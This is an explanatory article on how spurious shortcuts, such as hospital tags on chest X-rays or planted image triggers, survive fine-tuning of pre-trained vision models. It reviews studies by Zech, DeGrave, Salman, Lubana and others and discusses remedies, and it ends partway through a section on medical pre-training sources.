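# Removing inherited shortcuts from pre-trained vision models

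## What a vision model can inherit from pre-training

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns a prediction, such as the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Most medical vision models start from a network that someone else has already trained on a very large collection of images. The medical team then trains it further on its own, much smaller collection. The first stage is called pre-training and the second is called fine-tuning. A foundation model is a large pre-trained model intended for many later tasks.

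Pre-training can teach a network to rely on misleading cues as well as useful ones. For example, a network may rely on a text label that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays, and make little use of the lungs. Such reliance is an inherited shortcut if it comes from pre-training and remains after fine-tuning. The team that fine-tunes the model usually cannot see the pre-training images, so it cannot search them for the cause. Researchers have tried four kinds of remedy: changing the fine-tuning data, adding a penalty to training, editing the network itself, and machine unlearning. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen examples, called the forget set, had never been in its training data.

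### Pre-training and fine-tuning

In an image classifier, a stack of layers φ turns an image x into a list of numbers called features. A last layer with weights W then turns the features into an answer by computing the score W·φ(x). Pre-training sets the weights in φ, commonly in one of three ways.

In supervised pre-training, every image has a label, and training adjusts the network's weights until it predicts the labels well. The images usually come from ImageNet, a large database of everyday photographs. Contrastive pre-training uses no labels. The software makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its brightness, and training makes the features of the two copies more alike and those of different images less alike. Image-text pre-training applies a similar method to pairs of images and texts, such as X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them. A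 second network turns each text into numerical features, and training brings each image's features closer to those of its own text and further from those of other texts.

A model can learn irrelevant details by any of these routes. If a label is more common in images from one scanner, features that detect the scanner help predict the label. Two crops of the same X-ray share the contrast and noise of the machine that took it, which makes them easier to match. When reports mention a portable machine, image-text training rewards features that detect portable machines.

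A team replaces the last layer of the pre-trained network with a new one for its own task. It can then train all the weights, in both φ and W (full fine-tuning), or keep φ fixed and train only W (frozen-feature training, or linear probing). DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, did both with DenseNet-121, a standard network pre-trained on ImageNet. Their new last layer had 15 outputs, one for COVID-19 and 14 for other chest findings. Full fine-tuning of such a network adjusts about seven million weights, while frozen-feature training adjusts only the 15,000 or so in the last layer, which reads the 1,024 features.

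Those numbers help to explain why pre-trained models are attractive in medicine, where labelled images are scarce. For *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2021) had 4,172 children's X-rays to train a pneumonia classifier, so they started from a network pre-trained on 224,316 X-rays of adults. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, explain that starting from pre-trained weights shortens training, helps it converge and can reduce overfitting. They also describe two drawbacks that can make a model rely more on irrelevant features. Networks built for ImageNet take small images, so teams shrink their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels and lose fine detail, and the pre-trained weights contain no information about pneumonia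 being in the lungs.

### Spurious features and shortcuts

A spurious feature is something in the image that goes with the label in some data but has no bearing on the true answer. Suppose a hospital's portable scanner prints the word "portable" in the corner of each X-ray, and staff use that scanner for patients too ill to walk. Pneumonia will then be more common among X-rays with that word, although the word has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. If a model relies on the word to predict pneumonia, that reliance is a shortcut. Some papers call this the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to its questioners' faces.

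The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise only from how a dataset was collected. The printed word is an example of the second kind. The correlation between chest tubes and collapsed lungs is closer to the first, because doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, so the two appear together in many hospitals. A model that detects the tube might do well almost everywhere but still, as Zech and colleagues warn, miss emergency department patients who haven't been treated yet.

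Ordinary training does little to discourage any of this. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) divides a dataset into groups, each a combination of a true label and a spurious feature, such as pneumonia with the word or pneumonia without it. Training minimises the sum of p × L over all groups, where p is a group's share of the examples and L is the model's average error in that group. If the patients who break the pattern make up only 2% of the data, they contribute very little to that sum, so the model will tend to use the word where it is easier to learn than the look of an infected lung.

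Worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy in the group where it does worst, shows the problem. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have pneumonia.

| Group | Patients | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, word in the corner | 180 | 176 | 98% |
| Pneumonia, no word | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| No pneumonia, no word | 780 | 772 | 99% |
| No pneumonia, word in the corner | 20 | 9 | 45% |
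| All patients | 1,000 | 962 | 96% |

Overall accuracy is 96%, and the model finds 181 of the 200 pneumonia cases. But 15 of the 19 cases it misses are among the 20 pneumonia patients without the word, so worst-group accuracy is only 25%. With 20 patients, that figure is a rough estimate, and calculating it requires knowing which feature to split by.

### Shortcuts, rare groups and planted triggers

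A pre-trained model can also fail for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, such as having seen few patients of a given kind in pre-training. The network that Chen and colleagues reused was pre-trained only on X-rays of adults, so its features may describe a small child's chest poorly. In that case the model lacks useful features and has no misleading one to remove, and the obvious remedy is more images of children.

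This weakness and a shortcut can look identical in a table of accuracies, because each appears as one group with low accuracy. A counterfactual test helps to tell them apart by adding or removing one feature in an image and measuring how the prediction changes. If pasting the word "portable" onto a healthy patient's X-ray raises the predicted probability of pneumonia, the model has a shortcut. If the model does badly on children's X-rays with or without the word, the cause is probably something else. Each fault can also worsen the other. Ye and colleagues note that when one group dominates the data, a model can come to rely on correlations that do not hold for the smaller groups.

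A planted trigger is a pattern that someone has deliberately tied to a label in the training data, such as a small white square on images marked "healthy". Security researchers call the result a backdoor. After training, it works much like a shortcut. Planted triggers are convenient for experiments because the researcher knows exactly what the pattern is, can add it to any test image, and can count how often it changes the model's answer.

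A trigger may be too easy a stand-in for natural shortcuts, because it is usually small and always looks the same. Natural cues can be spread over the whole picture. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell which hospital system an X-ray came from, then divided each of 100 images into 49 regions. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough on their own to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. Showing that a method can remove a white square doesn't show that it could remove a cue this widespread.

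### Two studies of chest X-rays

The same study is one of the best-known demonstrations of what shortcuts can do in medicine. Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia rates were 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They fine-tuned DenseNet-121 on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana X-rays as an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

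The model trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. The first score is misleading, because the same model scored only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone. Mixing the two sets of patients raised the score, probably because the model could tell the hospitals apart and adjust its estimates accordingly. A rule that ignores the images and ranks patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scores 0.861 on the same test. The network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One of its cues was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

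To check this explanation, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score on new patients from those hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise because they rest on only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too wide to be noise.

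Data from a single hospital can also contain shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers learned only after going through images by hand.

COVID-19 detection is a more extreme case. Early in the pandemic, several teams trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset from 112,120 NIH images and a public collection of 408 images, largely cropped from scientific articles. In data like these, two of the four groups in the table above are empty or nearly empty, so worst-group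 accuracy is not meaningful. Ye and colleagues' definition of a spurious correlation requires the feature to occur with more than one label, while *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* counts even a perfect correlation as spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the task. The COVID-19 data are a reason to prefer the broader definition, since it still applies when each source supplies only one label.

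DeGrave and colleagues report that the fully fine-tuned model had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources as its training data, but 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. It therefore lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Training on the Spanish data, where positives and negatives came from the same region, did not help. That model had an AUC of 0.995 on Spanish images and 0.70 on the other dataset.

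The team then ran a counterfactual test, swapping the left and right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The model's estimate for the negative image rose from roughly one in a million to about even odds, while its estimate for the positive image fell but stayed above 98%. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The sizes of these changes mean little from a single pair of images, but heat maps of influential pixels also frequently highlighted the markers. Testing at another hospital will not always catch such cues. A patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam were recognisable across the datasets, so a model that relies on either could keep part of its score at a new hospital for the wrong reason.

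There is no record of these detectors harming patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school at the University of Washington, that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent". At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

Both studies show that shortcuts are dangerous, but not that models inherit them from pre-training. The networks started from ImageNet, whose photographs carry no diagnoses, and learned the link between marker and disease later, from the X-rays used for the task. DeGrave and colleagues also trained an older network, AlexNet, from random weights, and the gap between hospitals was no smaller. Showing inheritance requires fine-tuning a model that already has the shortcut, and experiments of that kind have found shortcuts that survive.

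It is hard to say how common shortcuts are in published medical models, because few researchers look for them. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a scoping review in a 2025 journal volume, and analysed 37 of them in detail. They conclude that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it. This doesn't show whether the rate of shortcuts is high or low. A team choosing a pre-trained model will often find nothing about shortcuts in the paper that introduced it, and will have to run the checks itself.

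## Why fine-tuning can leave a shortcut in place

Fine-tuning can leave a shortcut unchanged if the shortcut causes no errors on the new data. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument precise for a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. The argument applies only partly to deep networks, which are not linear, but it shows which property of the fine-tuning data matters most.

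### The argument for a linear model

Let x be the list of input values that describe an image, w the model's weights and y the correct answer. The score w·x is the sum of the input values, each multiplied by its weight. Gradient descent improves the weights in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, a list of how steeply the loss rises with each weight. It then multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from w.

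Salman and colleagues name squared loss in their text but write out the gradient of logistic loss. The argument holds for both. For half the squared error, ½(w·x − y)², the gradient from one image is

(w·x − y) · x

and for logistic loss, with y equal to 0 or 1, it is

(σ(w·x) − y) · x

where σ converts a score into a probability between 0 and 1. In both formulas the bracket is a single number, the model's error on that image. The gradient is therefore a multiple of x, and every step moves the weights along one of the fine-tuning images or a combination of them.

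If a direction u is at right angles to every fine-tuning image x, so that u·x = 0, no gradient step can change w·u. If pre-training made w·u large, it stays exactly as large, and the model responds to u as strongly as it did before fine-tuning. This remains true with random batches and with momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps, because both only add gradients together. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight separately, can change w·u unless u corresponds to a single weight.

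Salman and colleagues assume that there are fewer training images than input values per image, which is common with raw pixels. A linear classifier for images of 224 by 224 grey pixels has 50,176 weights, so fine-tuning it on a set the size of Chen and colleagues' 4,172 X-rays would leave at least 46,004 independent directions in its weights unchanged. A given shortcut may not lie in one of these directions, but one that relies on a hospital's printed tag would if the corner where the tag would appear were black (a value of zero) in every new image.

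### Three kinds of fine-tuning data

An invented model with two inputs shows what happens to the shortcut. The first input, *lesion*, is +1 if the lungs show disease and −1 if they don't, so it always equals the label. The second, *tag*, is +1 if the image has hospital A's tag, −1 if it has hospital B's and 0 if it has none. The model computes the score w1·lesion + w2·tag and predicts disease if the score is above zero.

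Most sick patients in the pre-training data came from hospital A, and the model starts fine-tuning with weights of 0.4 for the lesion and 1.2 for the tag. A healthy patient at hospital A scores −0.4 + 1.2 = +0.8, a false positive. The outcome of fine-tuning with half squared loss depends on how tags appear in the new data.

| Tags in the fine-tuning data | Final weights (lesion, tag) | Score of a healthy patient at hospital A |
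|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.4, 1.2 | +0.8 |
| Absent | 1, 1.2 | +0.2 |
| Balanced (independent of the label) | 1, 0 | −1 |
| Correlated (always match the label) | 0.1, 0.9 | +0.8 |

If the new images have no tags, the gradient for the tag weight w2 is the model's error times zero, so w2 stays at 1.2. The lesion weight rises to 1, where every new image gets exactly the right score and the error is zero. The healthy patient at hospital A is still a false positive, and a sick patient at hospital B scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and is missed. The model would have perfect accuracy on held-out images from the same untagged source.

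With balanced data, each hospital's tag appears equally often on sick and healthy patients. The lesion terms then cancel in the average gradient for w2, so the gradient equals w2 and each step multiplies w2 by (1 − learning rate). At a learning rate of 0.1, the healthy patient at hospital A gets a negative score after six steps, and fifty steps reduce w2 to about 0.006. This works only if tags are common enough, because w2 shrinks a hundred times more slowly when only 1% of the images have one.

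In correlated data the tag equals the label, so both weights have the same gradient, w1 + w2 − 1. Their sum has to fall from 1.6 to 1, so each weight falls by 0.3. The healthy patient at hospital A still scores +0.8 after fine-tuning. A model trained from zero would end with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and give this patient a score of zero, so starting from the pre-trained weights makes the result worse. Salman and colleagues' argument applies here too. The only inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so no training step can change the difference between the two weights.

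Real data usually fall somewhere between these cases, and which one is closest largely decides which remedy can work.

The choice of loss also affects the predictions. Logistic loss never reaches zero, so without tags in the data the lesion weight keeps growing. At a learning rate of 0.1, the lesion weight passes 1.2 after about 26 steps, and the false positive disappears even though the tag weight hasn't changed. A tag still shifts an image's score by 1.2, which is enough to change the diagnosis of a patient whose lesion is faint.

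### Why weight decay rarely helps

Most training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At the low learning rates used in fine-tuning, it has almost no effect on weights that go unused during fine-tuning. Each step multiplies an unused weight by (1 − learning rate × decay). With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay of 0.01, 99.8% of the weight remains after 10,000 steps, and halving it would take about 3.5 million steps.

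In one experiment, Salman and colleagues fine-tuned on 970 photographs of cats and dogs for about 100 steps, with a learning rate of 0.005 and a weight decay of 0.00005. An unused weight would keep more than 99.9% of its size here too, even allowing for momentum. Decay matters more at the settings people use to train from scratch. A learning rate of 0.1, a decay of 0.0001 and a momentum of 0.9 would leave an unused weight at about 37% of its size after 10,000 steps.

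### From linear models to deep networks

In ordinary fine-tuning, unlike in the example, the team discards the old last layer, so an inherited shortcut must lie in the features φ. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to a network with two linear layers, whose score is v·Bx, where the matrix B computes the features and v is the last layer. The gradient for B again consists of multiples of the fine-tuning inputs, so the features respond to a direction u perpendicular to those inputs exactly as before. But the last layer changes, so the effect of u on the score can grow or shrink.

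The linear argument is weaker still for a convolutional network such as DenseNet-121, whose first layer applies the same small filters, 7 pixels wide, all over the image. Printed letters and ribs both consist of edges, so the filters that respond to a tag keep changing even if no new image has one. Later layers add non-linear steps in which many features share the same weights. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning of small non-linear networks distorts their pre-trained features from the start of training. A method that pulls the weights towards their pre-trained values kept the distortion low. However, a distorted feature may still respond to the tag. The linear argument is therefore a reason to expect a shortcut to survive in a deep network, but only an experiment can establish that it does.

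A shortcut is more likely to survive when the pre-trained layers are frozen. Suppose the pre-trained network in the example supplies a single feature, 0.4·lesion + 1.2·tag, and the team trains only a last layer with one weight, which multiplies that feature. Training on untagged images raises the weight to 2.5, because the lesion part is too small on its own. This also raises the tag part from 1.2 to 3, so the healthy patient at hospital A now scores +2. Training on balanced data lowers the weight to 0.25, but the patient still scores +0.2, because no last layer can separate the two parts. Full fine-tuning could separate them. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, balancing likewise removed a planted trigger under full fine-tuning but not with frozen features.

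If a network represented the lesion and the tag with separate features, a new last layer could give the tag's feature a weight of zero. Real networks vary in how well they separate spurious features from useful ones. According to *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), a linear model on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, had better worst-group accuracy when it used only the 50 neurons least tied to the background. The same selection made results worse with DINOv2, a large model pre-trained without labels. The most likely explanation is that individual neurons in DINOv2 mix spurious and useful information.

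A small learning rate can preserve a shortcut even when the data would eventually correct it. In the balanced case, 10,000 steps at a rate of 0.00002 lower the tag weight only from 1.2 to 0.98. Deep networks can change faster because millions of weights move at once, but their early features often survive. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuning at learning rates often ten to a thousand times lower than in pre-training. In one test, they built a network that counted one letter in a string, then fine-tuned it to count another. The two counts always differed by the same amount in the new data, so the network could keep its old counting method and add a constant.

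Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely altered what the network had learned to do. It added a thin "wrapper" on top, and removing a few weights or neurons often brought the old behaviour back. They tested synthetic tasks and small language models, so the result is only suggestive for medical images. But it does mean a fine-tuned model can stop showing a shortcut while still containing most of what produced it.

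Training also slows down once the loss is close to zero, because the gradient is scaled by the model's error. With logistic loss, a sick patient who already scores 6 contributes an error of only 0.0025. If a tag helps to produce that score, training does little to reduce the model's reliance on it, and the accuracy figures don't reveal the problem because the answer is correct. Images on which the tag gives the wrong answer still produce large errors, so a few of them can affect training more than many ordinary ones.

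### Linear paths between models

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied the problem using the geometry of the loss landscape. They trained deep networks to use a spurious feature, fine-tuned them on images without it, and examined models whose weights lie between those of the original and fine-tuned networks.

Lubana and colleagues define mechanistic similarity using interventions, each of which changes one property of an image, as a counterfactual test does. A model is invariant to an intervention if its average loss stays the same when that property takes random values. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of interventions. In the hospital example, the inherited model and the one fine-tuned without tags are similar, because randomising either the lesion or the tag would raise the loss of both. A model with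 a weight of 1 on the lesion and 0 on the tag is different, because the tag doesn't affect it. The definition is all-or-nothing, so a tag weight of 0.01 would count the same as one of 1.2. In their experiments, Lubana and colleagues compare accuracies instead.

Next comes the path. If θ1 and θ2 are the full sets of weights of two models with low loss, the straight line between them consists of the models

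θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ1 + t·θ2, for t from 0 to 1.

Two models are linearly connected if the loss along the straight line between their weights never rises above a linear interpolation of the losses at its ends. A rise above that value is called a loss barrier. Reordering the neurons in a layer changes the list of weights without changing any prediction, so the comparison allows neurons to be reordered before the line is drawn.

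Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two low-loss models cannot be linearly connected, even after reordering their neurons, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. If they are right, the lack of such a connection between a fine-tuned model and its pre-trained parent would be evidence that fine-tuning had changed what the model relies on. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connections are common between models that share the early part of their training, as a fine-tuned model does with its parent. Most fine-tuned models may therefore keep their parent's shortcuts, but the conjecture does not establish this because it covers only models that cannot be connected.

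The conjecture alone does not support that conclusion, because it doesn't rule out a linear connection between models that work differently. The correlated case above is a counterexample. Weights of (0.1, 0.9) and (1, 0) both give zero loss when the tag matches the label, and so does every point between them, yet the first model uses the tag and the second does not. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, warns that models with no barrier between them may still use different mechanisms.

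According to a theorem in the paper's appendix, two models that rely on features of different complexity are not linearly connected. Complexity here means the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer and features that predict the label perfectly, so the evidence for deep networks is experimental.

Those experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Lubana and colleagues added a 3-pixel-wide box, whose position indicated the category, to a chosen share of the images. They trained two standard networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-13, on these images, then fine-tuned them on images without boxes for 100 passes through the data. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned model stayed linearly connected to its parent on images with boxes, and the two responded similarly when the researchers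 removed or moved the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two models, and the fine-tuned model no longer depended on the box.

A large learning rate removes the shortcut, but with only 2,500 clean images it also destroyed useful features, so accuracy on ordinary pictures was poor.

At small learning rates, fine-tuning removed the reliance on boxes only when every pre-training image had a box that matched its category. Those networks had learned nothing about the objects themselves, so they had to learn something new to do the new task. A partial shortcut was harder to remove because the network already had enough useful features to do well without changing much. A medical foundation model is more likely to resemble the partial case, since it will usually have learned something about anatomy alongside any hospital tag.

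### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

Lubana and colleagues turned the finding into a training method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, which deliberately creates a loss barrier between the new model and the old one. It needs a small clean dataset without the spurious feature and a labelled dataset that contains it. The method minimises

L = L_clean + L_barrier + (1/K)·L_invariance

where K is the number of categories. The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the clean images.

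The barrier term picks a random point on the line between the current weights and the pre-trained ones, measures that model's loss on images with the spurious feature, and penalises the difference between that loss and a target of 1. This pushes the model towards a region with no linear connection to the pre-trained model. The target keeps the loss from growing without limit. The invariance term adds up the squared distances between each category's average features in the two datasets, so that images of dogs, for example, produce similar average features with and without the box.

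The results below are for a ResNet-18 pre-trained on images of which 80% had boxes. Each method then used 2,500 clean images. For the last column, Lubana and colleagues replaced the photograph and kept the box, so the best score is near 10%, which is what guessing would give. All figures are percentages.

| Method | No box | Box matches the category | Box moved at random | Photograph replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
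| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 65.1 | 81.8 | 27.0 | 53.2 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |

On images without boxes, the two versions of ordinary fine-tuning are about as accurate as connectivity-based fine-tuning. When the box is moved, the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning at the smaller learning rate falls from 69.9% to 15.7%, while that of connectivity-based fine-tuning barely changes. Connectivity-based fine-tuning also keeps most of the benefit of pre-training, since a network trained from scratch on the same 2,500 images reached only 47.5%.

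Connectivity-based fine-tuning removed the shortcut less completely on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, where the box's colour and position together indicated the category. When 80% of the pre-training images had boxes, the fine-tuned model scored 34.6% without a box, 69.3% with a matching one and 23.0% with a random one. It still used the box, though less than after ordinary fine-tuning, when it scored 99.0% with a matching box and 11.4% with a random one.

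Both added terms matter. Without the barrier term, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with a matching box rose to 89.9%, a sign that the shortcut partly remained. Without the invariance term, the method could reverse the shortcut instead of removing it. In a third dataset, which joined each photograph to a picture of clothing that indicated its category, accuracy was 71.3% without the clothing and 20.1% with it, because the model had learned to treat the clothing as evidence against the correct answer.

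In all these tests, the researchers added the spurious features themselves. The categories also stay the same after fine-tuning, whereas a hospital often has a new task and a new last layer. The need for labelled images with the spurious feature is a bigger obstacle. The experiments used the 47,500 pre-training images, which a hospital usually cannot access. A team that knows about a tag could paste it onto its own images instead, but it could then also balance the tags across sick and healthy patients, which is a simpler remedy to try first.

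### When fine-tuning adds a second shortcut

Fine-tuning data can contain spurious features too. Suppose the untagged images in the hospital example have a ward marker that always matches the label. Fine-tuning raises the lesion weight from 0.4 to 0.7 and the marker weight from 0 to 0.3, while the tag weight stays at 1.2. A healthy patient with hospital A's tag and the ward marker then scores −0.7 + 1.2 + 0.3 = +0.8, compared with +0.2 when fine-tuning added no shortcut.

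*LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) states the general result that a fine-tuned linear model can rely on spurious features from both pre-training and fine-tuning. One of the two steps in the argument comes from work on data mixing by Xue and colleagues. The result assumes that the two stages have different spurious features. If they share one, the correlated case applies.

Roh and colleagues also give a numerical example in which the fine-tuned model has an average error of 2, twice that of either the pre-trained model or one trained from scratch. Their four test cases are unfavourable because the two spurious features always push the score in the same direction. When the features push in opposite directions, they cancel, and the same model can be exactly right. Combining shortcuts therefore makes a model less predictable but does not make every prediction worse.

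Their clearest evidence from real data comes from a language model that they fine-tuned to predict ratings from book reviews and tested on reviews of other products. Its typical error was 2.03 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.76 when they trained only the last layer and 1.49 when they trained the whole network from scratch. The theory predicts this pattern, but missing features could also cause it, and the experiment does not identify any particular shortcut.

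The LEVI method combines a large pre-trained model with a small network trained from scratch on the new data. Small connecting layers take the small network's outputs together with those of several layers of the large model, and each connecting layer makes its own prediction. The small network has no shortcuts from pre-training, so the combination should depend less on them.

Roh and colleagues tested LEVI on photographs of the retina, training on high-resolution images and testing on low-resolution ones. LEVI graded diabetic eye disease correctly in 75.2% of the low-resolution images, compared with 74.2% for full fine-tuning and 71.2% for training only the last layer. Full fine-tuning did better than training only the last layer, the reverse of the result for product reviews. The comparison did not include a version trained from scratch. LEVI's gain of one percentage point over full fine-tuning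 could come as easily from the extra network's new features as from weaker shortcuts.

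## Experiments on what survives fine-tuning

To show that a shortcut is inherited, an experiment needs two models that differ only in whether they learned the shortcut during pre-training. If both then go through the same fine-tuning, any consistent difference in how they respond to the spurious feature comes from pre-training. In the best-known vision experiments of this kind, Salman and colleagues found that shortcuts often survived fine-tuning, though their strength depended on the fine-tuning data and on which layers could change.

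### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

Salman and colleagues first planted a trigger by adding a yellow square to some of the photographs in ImageNet's 118 dog categories, leaving the labels unchanged. They trained one ResNet-18 on the altered ImageNet and another on the original. They then fine-tuned both models on smaller datasets without yellow squares, covering subjects such as birds, aircraft, food and cars.

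The new tasks often had no category for dogs, so the researchers could not simply count how often the square produced the answer "dog". They used the attack success rate instead:

ASR = P( C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y )

Here x is an image, y its correct label, C the model and T(x) the same image with the square added. The formula gives the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong once they have the square. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and adding the square makes it fail on 200 of those 800. Its attack success rate is 25%. Some of those failures may occur because the square hides part of the object, so the figure means little without the second model. If the model with the clean parent has a rate of 5%, about 20 percentage points come from the altered pre-training. (These numbers are invented, since Salman and colleagues present their results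 as charts.)

With frozen features, the square caused more errors in models with the altered parent on every kind of target data. Full fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not remove it, though this result may depend partly on the choice of network. In an appendix, Salman and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with other standard architectures. The square still worked on all of them with frozen features, but under full fine-tuning they all seemed more robust than ResNet-18, which the paper used for all its main results.

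Adding the square to more of the dog pictures made the pre-trained model more sensitive to it, as expected, but the fine-tuned models showed no such trend. The trigger survived fine-tuning even when only a small percentage of the dog pictures had the square. This may be because fine-tuning builds a new last layer, whose use of the square depends more on the new task than on how strongly the square once indicated a dog. For a hospital, a cue could therefore matter even if it was rare in the pre-training data.

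### Absent features and balanced features

None of those fine-tuning sets contained the square. When Salman and colleagues added squares equally often to every category, full fine-tuning removed the trigger's effect, but training on frozen features left part of it, as one would expect from the linear-model argument.

Results were less encouraging for natural features. In one test, the researchers pre-trained a model on pictures of cats and dogs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, chosen so that people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. They pre-trained a comparison model on pictures without people. After fine-tuning on pictures without people, the biased model was still highly sensitive to a person in the image, whether its features had been frozen or all its weights updated. Before fine-tuning, the comparison model was also slightly sensitive to people, although it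 had never seen one. Salman and colleagues suspect that it responded to other objects that tend to appear alongside people.

The other test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The task was to tell old faces from young ones, and the biased pre-training set had 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 4,000 old men. The comparison set had 2,500 of each. The researchers then fine-tuned on three sets of 10,000 faces, one all women, one 80% women and one half women. Each fine-tuning set had the same proportion of women among the old and the young, so sex did not predict age.

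According to the appendix, the model with the biased parent stayed more sensitive to sex than the comparison model in all three cases, under both kinds of training. So full fine-tuning on balanced faces did not remove the inherited sensitivity to sex, although full fine-tuning had removed the sensitivity to the yellow square. The main text and the appendix disagree about whether one of the charts shows the 80% set or the equal one, but the appendix reports both. The remaining sensitivity was not simply the old link between men and age, because its direction changed with the proportion of men in the fine-tuning data.

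The paper doesn't explain why balancing worked for the square and failed for faces. Training time may have contributed, since 20 passes through 10,000 faces in batches of 1,024 come to only about 200 steps. The signs of age and sex also overlap across the face, whereas a square in a photograph is easy to separate from the object. A longer run would help distinguish these explanations.

| Spurious feature | Fine-tuning data | Frozen features | Full fine-tuning |
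|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | No squares | Survived | Survived, more weakly |
| Yellow square | Squares equally common in all categories | Partly survived | Removed |
| People with dogs | No people | Survived | Survived |
| Sex as a sign of age | Women only | Survived | Survived |
| Sex as a sign of age | Both sexes, balanced across ages | Survived | Survived |

Salman and colleagues also tested cues that were already in ImageNet, without adding or strengthening them. ImageNet models associate a chain-like pattern with the category "chainlink fence" and a yellow circle with "tennis ball". CIFAR-10 has neither category. The researchers fine-tuned an ordinary ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, then laid the pattern or the circle over every test image. The model's predictions shifted heavily towards particular categories, even after full fine-tuning, while those of a model trained from scratch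 on CIFAR-10 stayed almost evenly spread. The fence pattern had similar effects on models for birds, flowers, food and scenes.

This is their most realistic test, but its control is weaker. The control model is trained from scratch, so it lacks everything that pre-training provides, including features unrelated to fences. The comparison shows that the sensitivity came from ImageNet pre-training, but it doesn't show that pictures of fences caused it. That would require a parent model trained on ImageNet without those pictures.

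### Photographs or medical scans as the starting point

Pre-training could also make a model more likely to learn certain shortcuts during fine-tuning. Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Source Matters* by comparing ResNet-50 models pre-trained on ImageNet with ones pre-trained on RadImageNet, a collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound images. The spurious features were in the fine-tuning data, so the experiment measures how readily each model learns a shortcut, not whether a shortcut from pre-training survives.

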